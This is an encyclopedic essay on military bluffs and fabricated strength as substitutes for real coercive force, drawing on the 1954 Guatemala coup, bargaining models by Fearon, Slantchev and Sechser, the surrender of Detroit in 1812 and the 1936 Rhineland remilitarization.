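# Bluffing and Fabricated Military Strength as a Substitute for Real Coercive Force

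## What a military bluff is, and what force does for subversion

A military bluff is a threat of force by a party that cannot or does not intend to carry it out and hopes the other side will give way without testing it. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) staged one against Guatemala in June 1954. About 300 exiles under Colonel Carlos Castillo Armas crossed the border from Honduras, while a few aircraft and a rebel radio station made the invasion seem much larger. Ten days later the elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, resigned.

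The CIA knew its rebel army in Guatemala was small. On 20 June, its director, Dulles (1954), told Eisenhower in *Memorandum by the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the President* that the outcome was very much in doubt. Recruits inside the country had brought the rebels to a little over 600 men, and success depended on keeping up "the impression of very substantial military strength" for a short time. The effort would probably start to fade if wider resistance did not arise within about a day, and the Guatemalan army could defeat the rebels if it chose to fight. According to EBSCO, one rebel radio broadcast suggested an invading force of perhaps 5,000, when fewer than 200 men had entered the country.

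Coercion means getting another party to act, or to refrain from acting, by threatening harm instead of inflicting defeat. Such a threat is called compellence when it is meant to make the target do something, and deterrence when it is meant to stop the target from doing something. The Guatemalan operation aimed to deter the army from leaving its barracks and to compel Árbenz to leave office.

Compellence fails more often than the balance of forces would suggest. *Goliath's Curse* (*International Organization*, 2010) argues that a state that gives in to one threat acquires a reputation for giving in, so it must consider future demands as well as the present one. The challenger could compensate for this with a smaller demand or a side payment, but strong challengers tend to underestimate the harm to the target's reputation and offer too little. The article's example is Finland, which refused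 Soviet demands in 1939 although nobody doubted that the Red Army existed. Even a bluff that the target fully believes can therefore win no more than a real army of the same size could win by threatening, which is sometimes nothing.

Subversion here means gaining control of a state from within, through its own parties, officials, police or media, instead of by open attack. Some scholars define it more broadly. In *A Measure Short of War*, Massari (2026) interviewed the historian Jill Kastner about the book of the same name that she wrote with the political scientist William Wohlforth. Kastner counts as subversion any targeted hostile action on a rival's territory that aims to weaken the rival or change its foreign policy. Much of the disagreement over whether subversion works depends on which of these two aims a writer has in mind.

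A fait accompli is a gain seized quickly, so that the other side must choose between accepting it and starting a fight. Russia did this to Ukraine in February 2014, when soldiers without insignia took over Crimea's parliament. Russia annexed the peninsula within weeks.

### Capability, resolve and battlefield deception

A capability bluff rests on forces or weapons that the threatener does not have, or has in far smaller numbers than it suggests. Soviet missile claims of the late 1950s are the standard case, and *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) studies the gap between what Soviet leaders threatened and what they could have done. In a resolve bluff, the threatener has the means but does not intend to use them. This kind is harder to expose. A spy or an aerial photograph can refute a claim about the number of missiles, but an intention leaves much less evidence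 to check, and often the only sure test is to defy the threat. False evidence can support either kind of bluff. In 1938, for example, Germany made sham preparations against Austria to suggest that an invasion was close.

The two kinds overlapped in Guatemala. On 27 June, the chief of the armed forces, Colonel Carlos Enrique Díaz, and four other senior commanders asked the US ambassador to call. *The Ambassador in Guatemala (Peurifoy) to the Department of State* (Peurifoy, 1954), the ambassador's cable that night, records Díaz saying that the army could cope with Castillo Armas's ground forces but not his aviation, and that Castillo Armas could not have got such arms without American acquiescence. So whatever effect the radio had on the public, the commanders had judged the rebel column about right, but they worried about who was backing it. Douglas Kraft, a historian quoted in The Foreign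 Service Journal (2004), writes that senior officers had begun to fear an American invasion if the rebels failed. The US Army was real, and the only uncertainty was whether Washington would send it. Peurifoy never threatened an invasion, and when Díaz hinted at American involvement, the ambassador threatened to walk out.

Battlefield deception differs from either kind of bluff, though it can use the same dummy tanks and invented units. It is meant to hide where or when an attack will come, so that the defender has forces in the wrong place when it does. The attacker intends to fight and has the troops to do it, whereas a bluffer wants to avoid fighting. Battlefield deception can also end once the real attack has succeeded, but a bluff has to hold for as long as the gain depends on it.

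### Four jobs of outside force in a takeover

A faction that wants to take over a state from within is usually weaker than that state's own police and army. Outside force has made up the difference in four ways. It has kept the government from using its police and army, won over officials and waverers, kept other powers from intervening, and kept the new rulers in power afterwards. How far a bluff can replace real force depends on which of these purposes it serves.

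A takeover can succeed without defeating the army if the army stays out. Taylor, in *The Army and the Revolution, 1917*, judges that the Bolsheviks would have failed if the Imperial Russian armed forces had put up concerted resistance. No foreign power arranged for the Russian army to stay out, but one did so in Guatemala, largely by influencing what people believed. Díaz told Peurifoy that he had 500 regular troops in the capital and 2,500 armed reservists, besides units at the front. This was more than enough to defeat 600 rebels, but he proposed to use the force against his own president.

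Some of the force was real, and that small amount of violence made the rest believable. In a telephone call between Allen Dulles and his brother John Foster, the secretary of state, which the State Department has published, the bombing was described as "excellent and effective". On the day of the resignation, rebel aircraft also sank a British coffee freighter by mistake. Still, the officers' picture of the raids was exaggerated. Díaz described two towns as virtually wiped out, with buzzards feeding on the dead in Zacapa, but *Time* magazine's reporting that August implies a death toll in the dozens for the whole campaign.

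Peurifoy's cables point to Árbenz's loss of army support, since Díaz reported that the very tired president said he could not continue without it. The CIA later told a different story. In a passage reproduced by the College of Wooster, the agency's own historian, Nicholas Cullather, describes a "legend" among officials that Árbenz had lost his nerve under the air attacks and propaganda. *CIA and Assassinations* (Doyle and Kornbluh, 1997) relates Cullather's finding that the operation "barely succeeded". The agency told Eisenhower that one of its rebels had died, when its own records showed at least four dozen dead. With the failures left out of the agency's account, the coup became a model. The method then failed against Fidel Castro at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, as ADST, the American diplomatic oral-history archive, notes. A bluff of this kind cannot defeat forces that fight, as Castro's did.

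Officials and waverers are the easiest people to sway by changing what they believe, because each one's choice depends on what the others will do. Someone who expects the government to fall is better off leaving early, whether or not an army is coming. In Guatemala, pilots were already defecting, and Dulles's memorandum describes senior officers whose attitudes rose and fell daily, some of them willing to act given "just a little more time or just a little more justification".

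A bluff can help remove a leader, but it gives the bluffer little control over who replaces him. An occupying army could have named Árbenz's successor on the first day. Díaz and his colleagues agreed to remove Árbenz, but in the same conversation they said that they would rather die than talk to Castillo Armas. Díaz wanted the presidency himself, and Castillo Armas got it only on 7 July, after negotiations in San Salvador.

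Keeping other powers out means deterring them, and a deterrent threat that works never has to be carried out, so in principle the force behind it need not exist. But a foreign government is harder to fool than the target regime, because it has its own intelligence service, is not under bombardment, and may have months to investigate. False strength should therefore work best against other powers when the takeover is over before they can respond, or when it involves weapons that outsiders cannot count. Guatemala offers little evidence on this, since no rival power was in a position to rescue Árbenz. The general pattern suggests that real forces do the most to restrain rival powers. Kastner told Massari that great powers mostly keep to propaganda and disinformation against each other because escalation would be too damaging, and that against weaker states "the gloves come off". *Realism and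 great power subversion* explains the same pattern as the result of states weighing likely gains against likely losses.

Holding power is the hardest of the four to fake, because the bluff has to last for years in front of people who can check it, while a bluff aimed at a general's decision has to last only a few days. Castillo Armas learned this within weeks, when his irregulars were camped at a half-built hospital on the edge of the capital and the regular army could see exactly how many there were. According to Time's *Guatemala Showdown*, in early August some of his officers humiliated a group of military cadets in a brothel, 80 cadets attacked the camp, and regular army units joined the attack. By dusk the army had made President Castillo Armas agree to disband his force, and it marched the survivors through the city like prisoners of war to a train for the Honduran border.

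He survived because other people had real strength. Colonel Elfego Monzón, the army's man in the junta, went from barracks to barracks and won pledges of loyalty from every command but one. Crowds came out for the president, and the junta's six-plane air force strafed the last base until it surrendered. Over the two days, 29 people died and 91 were wounded. This is only one case, and Guatemalan forces decided it, whereas Moscow sent armies when it faced the same problem in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

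### Does subversion need force behind it?

In *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer makes the most systematic argument that subversion is a weak instrument on its own. He argues that subversion works by secretly exploiting weaknesses in someone else's system, and that both the secrecy and the dependence on that system limit it. Subversion is slow because agents have to study the target, find a flaw and get access while staying hidden. Its effects tend to be weak because the parts of a system that could do the most damage are the hardest to reach. It is also hard to control, because the subverter holds only parts of an unfamiliar system, which may react in unexpected ways, and can lose those parts if discovered. Improving speed, intensity or control usually worsens the other two.

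Maschmeyer's examples come mostly from hacking. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged nuclear enrichment centrifuges, took at least five years to develop. An attempt to disrupt Ukraine's 2014 election took two months and failed because the hackers had missed the backups. Jason Healey, replying in Lawfare, granted that the trilemma hits on important truths but thought that it "overestimates the impact of subversion". Maschmeyer (2022) answered that cyber operations become less effective the more important and urgent the goal, which makes them poorly suited to taking over a country. In *Subversion*, he studies Russia's campaigns in Ukraine and the KGB's use of undercover agents against the Prague Spring, the Czechoslovak reform movement of 1968. He finds that the older methods are probably more versatile and more effective than cyber operations, although Moscow still ended up sending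 tanks into Czechoslovakia.

The trilemma also suggests why subverters want an army in the background. A military threat does not need to be secret, so they can make it as quickly as they like, and it adds an intensity that hidden agents lack.

Armed force was also present in most communist takeovers. *The Anatomy of Communist Takeovers* (Hammond and Farrell, 1975) lists 22 successes since 1917, by routes that include revolution, installation by the Red Army and free elections. In eleven of them, from Outer Mongolia and the Baltic states to Poland and North Korea, Soviet troops were already in the country or marched in. Chinese troops took Tibet. In six (Russia, Yugoslavia, Albania, North Vietnam, China and Cuba), the communists had their own armed forces. Communists came to power through elections in San Marino, Kerala and West Bengal, but the last two are Indian states, and the army answered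 to Delhi throughout. According to the Finnish review *Vallankumoukset ja politologia*, the book's foreword counts only seven spontaneous communist revolutions among about a hundred revolutionary changes in the period, and treats the takeovers as lessons in how to seize power.

Subversion has also had some real successes. Kastner's favorite example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who used bribes and a press campaign in the 1870s to nudge the French public toward keeping a republic. She compares subversion to fertilizer because it can make the difference, but one cannot always tell how much it mattered. That uncertainty also weakens the skeptics' case, since a quiet success may never be counted. In Iran in 1953, the CIA and British intelligence overthrew Mohammad Mosaddegh and gained, by Kastner's estimate, 25 years of strategic advantage before the revolution of 1979.

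These cases don't show that a state can be controlled without force. Bismarck wanted to influence France, not govern it. In Tehran, force did decide the outcome, but it was Iranian force, as royalist soldiers with tanks fought their way to Mosaddegh's house. Maschmeyer himself lists Crimea as subversion, although Russian troops were present throughout it. Influence can take little force, but control of a state has nearly always required armed men, whether foreign or the target's own.

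Of the takeovers on Hammond and Farrell's list, Czechoslovakia's in February 1948 fits this least well. Soviet troops had left at the end of 1945. The Communists held the interior ministry and had armed a workers' militia, and the army stood aside. President Edvard Beneš, who feared civil war and Soviet intervention, accepted the government the Communists wanted, although no Soviet division had crossed the border.

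## When a bluff can work: hidden strength and costly signals

Beneš did not know in 1948 whether Soviet troops would come, and a bluff depends on that kind of ignorance. Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or intentions that the other cannot directly see. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of how states exploit it.

Fearon asked why wars happen, given that they destroy things both sides value. Suppose two states dispute $100, and a war would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides cA and cB as fractions of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. Such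 deals always exist if the sides can divide the prize and do not enjoy gambling.

The two sides can miss these deals if they disagree about p. If each is certain of victory, war looks worth $80 to both, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. But it is still unclear why the disagreement would last, since rational leaders would realize that the enemy knows things they do not, and both sides could gain by sharing information. Fearon argues that each side also wants a better deal, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight.

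### Why a free claim carries little information

Suppose A is deciding how much territory to seize, and B can first announce how hard it would fight. If A took less whenever B threatened to fight hard, B would make that threat whether or not it meant it. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement. In Fearon's model, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. Announcements can be more credible when similar disputes recur often enough for a reputation to matter.

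Because some states bluff, honest ones also struggle to be believed. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

States also have reasons to hide strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan would have accepted a compromise, and better information might have persuaded Russia to offer one. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have hurt its chances of winning by revealing its plan.

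A costly signal is an act that persuades because a weaker or less determined party would lose too much by copying it. Fearon lists five common ones: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would hurt a leader politically at home if they proved false. However costly the act is, it must discourage the weak more than the strong, often by creating a real risk of war, which a determined state fears less.

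Fabricated strength is an attempt to get the effect of a costly signal without paying for it. A field of dummy tanks costs far less than an armored division and may look the same from the air. It persuades only because the target assumes that an army would need real tanks to make such a display.

### How much bluffing a target will put up with

A variation on Fearon's $100 example shows how often weak challengers can bluff. In this version, the prize is something the two sides cannot split, such as who governs a country. The target holds it, the challenger demands it, and they go to war if the target refuses. The prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 30. Half of all challengers are strong and half are weak. Each challenger knows its own strength, but the target does not.

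The target wins with probability 0.2 against a strong challenger and 0.8 against a weak one, so war is worth this much to it:

- against a strong challenger, 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10
- against a weak challenger, 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50

The target gets 0 if it yields, so it would prefer to yield to a strong challenger but fight a weak one. If it thinks the challenger is strong with probability q, its expected payoff from war is −10q + 50(1 − q), or 50 − 60q. This is negative only when q is above 5/6, so a target that is 80 percent sure the challenger is strong should still fight.

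A strong challenger expects 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50 from war, so it always makes the demand. A weak one expects −10 from war and gets 0 by staying quiet, so it gains from a demand only if the target may give way. Out of 100 challengers, 50 are strong, and all of them make the demand. If 10 of the 50 weak ones also make it, exactly 5/6 of the 60 demands come from strong challengers. So weak challengers can bluff one time in five. If they bluff more often, the target does better by always resisting, and every bluffer ends up in a losing war. If they bluff less often, the target does better by always yielding, which tempts more of them to bluff.

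The prospect of loss deters weak challengers from bluffing. A bluff wins 100 if the target yields and loses 10 if it fights, so bluffing breaks even when the target yields one time in eleven. If the target yielded more often, every weak challenger would bluff. The target therefore has to refuse ten demands in eleven, and most strong challengers have to fight even though they told the truth. If a failed bluff instead lost the challenger 100, perhaps by bringing down its government, the target could yield to half of all demands without inviting more bluffs. The bluffing rate would stay at one in five, because it depends on what the target stands to gain or lose. If weak challengers could withdraw a refused demand without penalty, all of them would bluff and the target would refuse everyone, as in Fearon's case of an announcement that carries no penalty.

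Suppose the target can now inspect challengers, for example by aerial photography, and the inspection exposes half of all bluffs and never mistakes a strong challenger for a weak one. If 20 weak challengers bluff, the inspection catches 10 and misses 10. The target again faces 60 demands that it cannot tell apart, 5/6 of them genuine. Weak challengers can therefore bluff two times in five, and as many bluffs get through as before. Passing the inspection makes a claim more credible, but the extra bluffs cancel that gain. The number that get through falls only if the inspection catches more than four bluffs in five, because every weak challenger is then already bluffing and no more can be added.

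That result assumes bluffers know about the inspection and adjust to it. If they kept bluffing one time in five, the inspection would halve the number of successful lies. A new way of checking claims should therefore work best before opponents learn of it.

### Bluffing with real troops

Slantchev (2005) argued in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that some bluffing survives even when states have to back their threats with soldiers. Some earlier models treated a signal as money spent whatever happens, others as a commitment that would hurt the state to abandon, and neither kind left room for bluffing. Slantchev's model allows some bluffing because it gives mobilization both effects. The state pays for mobilization whether or not it fights, and mobilization also raises its chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive than backing down.

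In Slantchev's model, a defender holds a territory and decides how much to spend protecting it, without knowing how much the challenger wants it. The challenger then decides whether to mobilize and how heavily. The defender can give up or resist, and if it resists, the challenger either attacks or backs down.

In one numerical case, the defender values the territory at 0.6, the challenger values it at anything from 0 to 1, and fighting would cost the challenger 0.35. The defender spends only 0.07. Challengers who value the territory below 0.33 do nothing, and all the others mobilize by spending 0.33, which is just enough to make the defender give up. Those with values between 0.33 and 0.42 are bluffing, since they would back down if the defender resisted. Bluffers make up 9 percent of all challengers and 13 percent of those who mobilize. The defender still gives way because 87 percent of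 the challengers who mobilize would fight, compared with 58 percent of all challengers. The defender could have deterred all the bluffers by spending about 0.28, but the extra spending would have exceeded the benefit.

Slantchev then cuts the challenger's cost of fighting to 0.01. The defender spends 0.25, and a challenger would have to spend 0.50 to frighten it off. No challenger bluffs when it must spend that much, and war follows 30 percent of mobilizations. So in this model bluffing occurs only where there is no danger of war, and only when the challenger's cost of fighting is high, because the defender spends less on defense against such a challenger. Slantchev suspects that bluffs always succeed here because only the challenger has private information. If the challenger were also unsure about the defender, it could bluff against one that was ready to fight.

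All of these are resolve bluffs, and the result applies only partly to invented forces. Real troops persuade the defender partly by worsening its prospects in a war, whereas dummy troops change only its estimate of those prospects. A capability bluffer can win the same concession with fewer resources, but if the defender discovers the deception, the bluffer lacks the forces to carry out its threat.

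### When the strong pretend to be weak

In the autumn of 1950, the United States had to decide whether to advance through North Korea toward the Chinese border. China issued warnings but showed little sign of preparing for war. In late November the American command estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. In fact, over 300,000 Chinese soldiers had crossed into Korea, marching at night and hiding by day. They defeated the offensive that General Douglas MacArthur launched on 24 November.

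*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) explains why China hid an army that might have stopped the American advance if the Americans had known about it. A strong state gets a better deal if its opponent knows it is strong, but if talks fail, it would rather face an opponent who thought it was weak and did not prepare. In the paper's model, a large demand reveals strength, and an opponent who rejects it arms before fighting. Strong states therefore sometimes make the small demand that a weak state would make, accepting a worse deal in exchange for surprise if war comes.

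Strong states feign weakness less often as the advantage of surprise grows. The opponent has more to fear from being caught unprepared, so it needs less suspicion to start arming. The strong state can prevent this only by making a very small demand.

Korea fits this logic, but scholars dispute the case. Some hold that China's threat was credible and Washington wrongly dismissed it, while others hold that China wanted to fight anyway, in which case there is no puzzle. The model's general point, that a target cannot infer an opponent's weakness from the absence of a costly signal, holds either way. This helps bluffers, because anyone who claims hidden forces or a secret weapon can plead secrecy when asked for proof.

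### Why powerful states' threats often fail

If these models are right, obvious strength should make threats work. The political scientist Todd Sechser tested this with a list of 210 threats in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) reports that the target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41.4 percent. Sechser included threats that look insincere in hindsight, since the targets could not have been sure at the time.

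| Circumstances of the threat | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 36.2% (59 of 163) |
| Challenger did not spend more | 59.6% (28 of 47) |
| Challenger alone had nuclear weapons | 18.2% (6 of 33) |
| Challenger had no such advantage | 45.8% (81 of 177) |
| Challenger moved troops or held conspicuous maneuvers | 50.0% (81 of 162) |
| Challenger made no show of force | 12.5% (6 of 48) |

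The last two rows support the theory of costly signals and explain why a weak state would want to stage a display. The other rows go against the common view that strength makes threats succeed. These simple comparisons do not prove that power causes failure, since powerful states may pick harder fights.

One explanation is the target's concern for its reputation, as in *Goliath's Curse*. Another, which Sechser sets out in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, is that strong states ask for more. The challenger in this model faces a target that may be tough or weak. It can make a small demand that both would accept, or a large one that only a weak target would accept. It gambles on the large demand if the probability of a tough target is below

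(weak target's war cost − tough target's war cost) ÷ (challenger's war cost + weak target's war cost).

Suppose war would cost the challenger 20, a weak target 20 and a tough target 10. The threshold is 10/40, or one quarter. Now suppose the challenger grows stronger, so its own cost falls to 10 and the targets' costs rise to 30 and 15. The threshold rises to 15/40, or three eighths, and the challenger takes gambles it would have refused before. If every probability of facing a tough target is equally likely at the outset, the chance of a failed threat rises from about 3 to about 7 percent. The stronger challenger still does better on average, because it gains more when a gamble succeeds.

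Reputation also gives weak targets a reason to bluff. They may refuse a demand they would otherwise accept so that the challenger thinks they are tough and asks for less next time. *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* (Sechser, 2022) compares Finland's resistance in 1939 with Ukraine's. Both wars began after Moscow's threats had failed, and in both the smaller army fought far better than Moscow planned for.

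A state that bluffs about its strength can take on these problems too, and may be tempted to demand what a great power would. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* describes a further difficulty, the assurance dilemma: the more credible a threat of punishment is, the less credible the promise to spare a target that complies. A bluffer can therefore exaggerate too much, because a target has little reason to give in if the invented army looks able to destroy it whether or not it complies.

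### Fear, haste and bias

Fearon deliberately left out biased leaders, leaders who cannot work through a complicated problem, and domestic politics, all of which matter a great deal in many real bluffs. The target in the example above fights at 80 percent and yields at 85, but no general under air attack can estimate an enemy's strength that precisely. Fear may make a leader yield on much weaker evidence, and haste may leave no time for an inspection.

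The target's biases can help or hurt a bluffer. Leaders who think their own soldiers are braver than the enemy's may ignore even a true warning. Leaders who already expect the worst may exaggerate the threat themselves, as the French did in 1936 when they mistook the small German force in the Rhineland for a much larger one.

Threats can also make a target more determined. *Coercion and Provocation* calls this effect provocation, traces it to reputation and honor, and uses survey experiments to test whether it exists. If it does, a display of strength could fail because the target believes it and becomes more determined to resist. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues more broadly that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is close to a coin toss. On that view, the models can help identify what makes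 bluffing more or less promising, but they can't predict whether a given bluff will work.

For takeovers from within, the models' most serious omission may be the differing interests within the target, which they treat as a single actor. In Guatemala, yielding meant Árbenz would lose his office, but it gave Colonel Díaz a chance to take it. A bluff too weak to persuade the president could still persuade his army officers, because they could protect themselves by giving up his presidency.

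## Small forces taken for large ones: Detroit 1812 and the Rhineland 1936

Unlike the bluff in Guatemala, which had to work on a group of ambitious officers, the one at Detroit had to work on one frightened general, William Hull, who commanded the American fort there. On 16 August 1812, in the first summer of the war between the United States and Britain, Hull surrendered the fort and about 2,500 soldiers and militiamen to a force of about 1,300. The British commander, Major General Isaac Brock, had roughly 300 regulars and 400 Canadian militia, and the Shawnee leader Tecumseh had brought about 600 Native warriors.

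Brock dressed militiamen in the regulars' cast-off red coats so they would pass for them. He also let the Americans capture a letter implying that 5,000 more warriors were available in the north. According to a much-repeated story, Tecumseh's men crossed a clearing in sight of the fort, circled back through the woods and crossed it again. Brock then demanded that Hull surrender and warned that he could not control the warriors once fighting began.

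Hull had reasons not to test whether Brock's force was as large as it looked. Tecumseh's warriors and British troops had already turned back two columns he sent to meet a supply convoy, about 400 of his men were away on a third attempt, and his daughter and grandchildren were inside the fort. Brock had read captured American letters and knew the garrison's morale was low, so he knew more about Hull's force than Hull knew about his. A court-martial later sentenced Hull to death for cowardice and neglect of duty, but President James Madison spared him. It is hard to tell how much the red coats and the letter added to fears Hull already had.

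The German march into the Rhineland on 7 March 1936 resembles Detroit on a larger scale in that the French overestimated the German force, by a factor of about five, but Germany did little that month to cause the mistake. The French government had also largely decided how to respond before there was a German force to count. The usual account, given briefly in German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources, is that about 30,000 soldiers marched in and French troops could quickly have stopped them, but the French government overestimated the Germans and did not want to act without Britain.

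### A deliberately modest operation

The Treaty of Versailles had demilitarized the Rhineland. Article 42, which *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence* reprints, forbade German fortifications west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometers east of it, and Article 43 forbade troops and maneuvers there. Germany accepted the zone again at Locarno in 1925, this time voluntarily, and Britain and Italy guaranteed it. The zone gave France a buffer and earlier warning of an attack. Parker (2011), in *The First Capitulation*, estimates that remilitarization moved the assembly areas for a German attack in the west forward by about a hundred miles.

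Under Locarno, France could act at once against a violation only if the breach was flagrant, amounted to unprovoked aggression, and made immediate action necessary because troops were gathering in the demilitarized zone. Otherwise it had to go first to the Council of the League of Nations. *Frankreich und die Remilitarisierung des Rheinlandes* (Giro, 2005), a German dissertation on the French response, cites a British legal opinion from February 1936 that even if a German move was unprovoked aggression, Britain need not come to France's aid at once unless Germany seemed about to attack France. Germany therefore had a legal reason to send a force that looked small and peaceful.

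*The Reoccupation of the Rhineland* (Watt, 1956) follows Hitler's adjutant, Friedrich Hossbach, in dating Hitler's decision to 12 February. The war minister, Werner von Blomberg, issued the order on 2 March. The Nuremberg trial transcript on PHDN (1945) records that it was marked top secret and went to the heads of the army, navy and air force. 7 March was a Saturday, when British ministers would be out of London. That morning, officials put a group of journalists on planes in Berlin, supposedly to see a ship launched in Hamburg, and flew them to the Rhine. At Cologne, the troops waited on the east bank until about midday, when Hitler told the Reichstag that they were crossing the bridges.

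The German force that entered the Rhineland on 7 March 1936 had about 19 infantry and 13 artillery battalions. Three of the infantry battalions, each with at most 800 men, went on to Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken, near the border. General Alfred Jodl testified at Nuremberg that only these three crossed the Rhine, according to the U.S. Army Military History Institute's annotated bibliography *Reoccupation of Rhineland, 7 Mar 1936* (2012). If the soldiers at Cologne also crossed the river, that number is too low and probably refers only to the battalions sent to the frontier.

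Germany already had about 30,000 armed state police, the Landespolizei, in the demilitarized zone. They lived in barracks and had military equipment and training, and the French Foreign Ministry had listed them as a treaty violation on 1 February. At noon on 7 March they joined the army. According to the U.S. Army Military History Institute's summary of the historian Robert O'Neill, they became four infantry divisions.

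Unlike Brock, who had wanted his force to look larger, the German government wanted its force in the Rhineland to look harmless. The propaganda ministry told newspapers to avoid warlike pictures and banned them from listing the units involved. A few days later, the war ministry wanted articles pointing out that a single harmless battalion, busy training recruits, faced the French at Saarbrücken. Giro notes that editors were to do this carefully, so that nobody would conclude that Germany felt weak.

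### What the different totals count

Totals for the German force differ by a factor of ten, mostly because writers count different people. An account published by the U.S. Naval Institute gives about 35,000 infantry and artillery and adds the police separately, while Watt includes the police in the same figure. The Naval Institute account fits the other evidence better.

| Total | Who is in it | Source |
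|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 | Soldiers who marched in | German History in Documents and Images |
| About 35,000 | Soldiers who marched in, without the police | U.S. Naval Institute |
| About 35,000 | Soldiers and armed police | Watt |
| About 54,000 | Soldiers and armed police, by the French consul general's count | Giro |
| About 100,000 | Soldiers, police, labor service and party formations absorbed over the next few weeks | U.S. Naval Institute |
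| 265,000 | French intelligence estimate, with members of every Nazi organization in the zone | Watt |
| 295,000 | French general staff estimate, with labor service and party formations | Giro |

The general staff reached 295,000 by adding up six groups:

- 30,000 soldiers
- 30,000 state police
- 30,000 men of the Reich Labor Service
- 150,000 men of the SA, the Nazi party's brownshirts
- 25,000 men of the SS
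- 30,000 drivers of the party's motor corps

The first two groups total 60,000, which is close to the truth. Jean Dobler, the French consul general in Cologne, had cabled Paris that the same two groups numbered about 54,000, and he later told a parliamentary inquiry that he had never dreamed of including the others. The SA had no weapons, the labor service drilled with spades, and the motor corps consisted of civilians who drove the SA and SS around. So four in five men on the French list were not soldiers in any useful sense. The staff also seems to have counted 15,000 policemen twice. The 265,000 in Watt is exactly 30,000 lower, so it may leave out one of the groups.

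For years the French had counted Germans outside the regular army as soldiers. On 18 January 1936, their top military committee put the whole German army at 790,000 by adding the labor service, SS and police to 520,000 regulars. Giro gives the real strength as about 350,000. In 1947 General Maurice Gamelin, who had been chief of the general staff in 1936, was still defending a figure of 900,000, arguing that the party formations had been ready to form combat units.

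O'Neill takes the 265,000 figure as a sign that Hitler's deception had worked. Years of uniformed Sunday parades probably did help, since foreign observers could not easily judge what the marchers could do in battle. But the French generals also had a motive to exaggerate, because a more dangerous Germany justified a bigger budget. The historian Peter Jackson, whom Giro cites, calls their estimate of the German army an absurd exaggeration meant to win money from politicians and the public. Whatever their motive, the generals were overstating Germany's strength to their own government, which helped Germany.

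### Full mobilization or nothing

France had the stronger army in 1936 but could not easily use only a small part of it. In *Contingency Plans for War in Western Europe, 1920-1940*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Jacobsen, Levine and Schwabe (1985) conclude that French plans allowed the country to mobilize its entire army fairly quickly "or to do nothing whatsoever". They trace this to the late 1920s, when France cut military service to one year. Voters would not support a large standing army, so the government built the Maginot Line, a belt of fortifications along the German border, and planned to defend it.

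After that, the peacetime army was mainly a training organization. Its 400,000 or so active soldiers taught recruits and formed the core of a wartime army of 3 million, and about 85 percent of its officers were reservists. If the government sent the active units into Germany, there would be little left to organize the mobilization. Gamelin could offer the following steps:

1. An alert of the frontier troops, which had put 54,600 men along the border by the evening of 8 March.
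2. The *couverture*, or covering force, of about 1.2 million men, which would take eight days to assemble and cost at least 30 million francs a day.
3. General mobilization.

The prime minister, Albert Sarraut, wanted a smaller operation, and on the evening of 9 or 10 March he called the service ministers and their chiefs of staff to his home to ask for a quick police action to push the German battalions out. They answered that even a limited operation needed about 1.5 million men, and that general mobilization would have to follow at once because nobody could predict the German response.

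An older scheme, Plan D of 1932, would have sent three infantry divisions, a cavalry division and a colonial brigade into the Saar, followed within six days by an army of 500,000 to occupy the rest of the zone. Gamelin now thought it would take three times as many men. General de Vaulgrenant had drawn up a more recent plan, but Sarraut testified that nobody told him about it. Gamelin proposed only limited moves, either taking the left bank of the Saar river or occupying Luxembourg, and neither would have removed German soldiers from Cologne. The Saar's inhabitants had also voted overwhelmingly to rejoin Germany 14 months earlier. General Tony Albord, who attended a meeting of senior commanders on 11 March, later wrote that France had only a hammer to hit a fly with.

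The air force was just as cautious. Its chief of staff, General Pujo, wanted all 112,000 of his men mobilized because he feared that 400 German aircraft would bomb Paris and Lyon, though the French air force was well ahead in planes and crews. Germany later used air displays to exploit the same fear.

One minister, Joseph Paul-Boncour, suggested that France try a bluff of its own by calling up recently discharged conscripts. Mussolini had made a similar threat in 1934 when he moved troops to the Brenner Pass, and Hitler had left Austria alone. The war minister, General Louis Maurin, replied that Mussolini had been trying to prevent something, whereas the Germans were already in the Rhineland. He thought a dictator would find it hard to back down. If the threat failed, France would have to fight or send the men home within weeks for the elections, and he preferred to take the humiliation now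 rather than after a call-up. His argument is sound, although this is his own account, given from memory when he was 78 and blind, and he had an interest in looking sensible.

### What Britain would support

French ministers agreed that they needed British support, but Britain did not want to fight over the zone. Before the crisis, the foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, had obtained a British promise to honor Locarno. On 7 March the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, insisted that France consult London before doing anything. Two days later, Eden promised the House of Commons that Britain would help if Germany attacked France or Belgium. Otherwise, he favored talks on the peace proposals Hitler had announced with the march.

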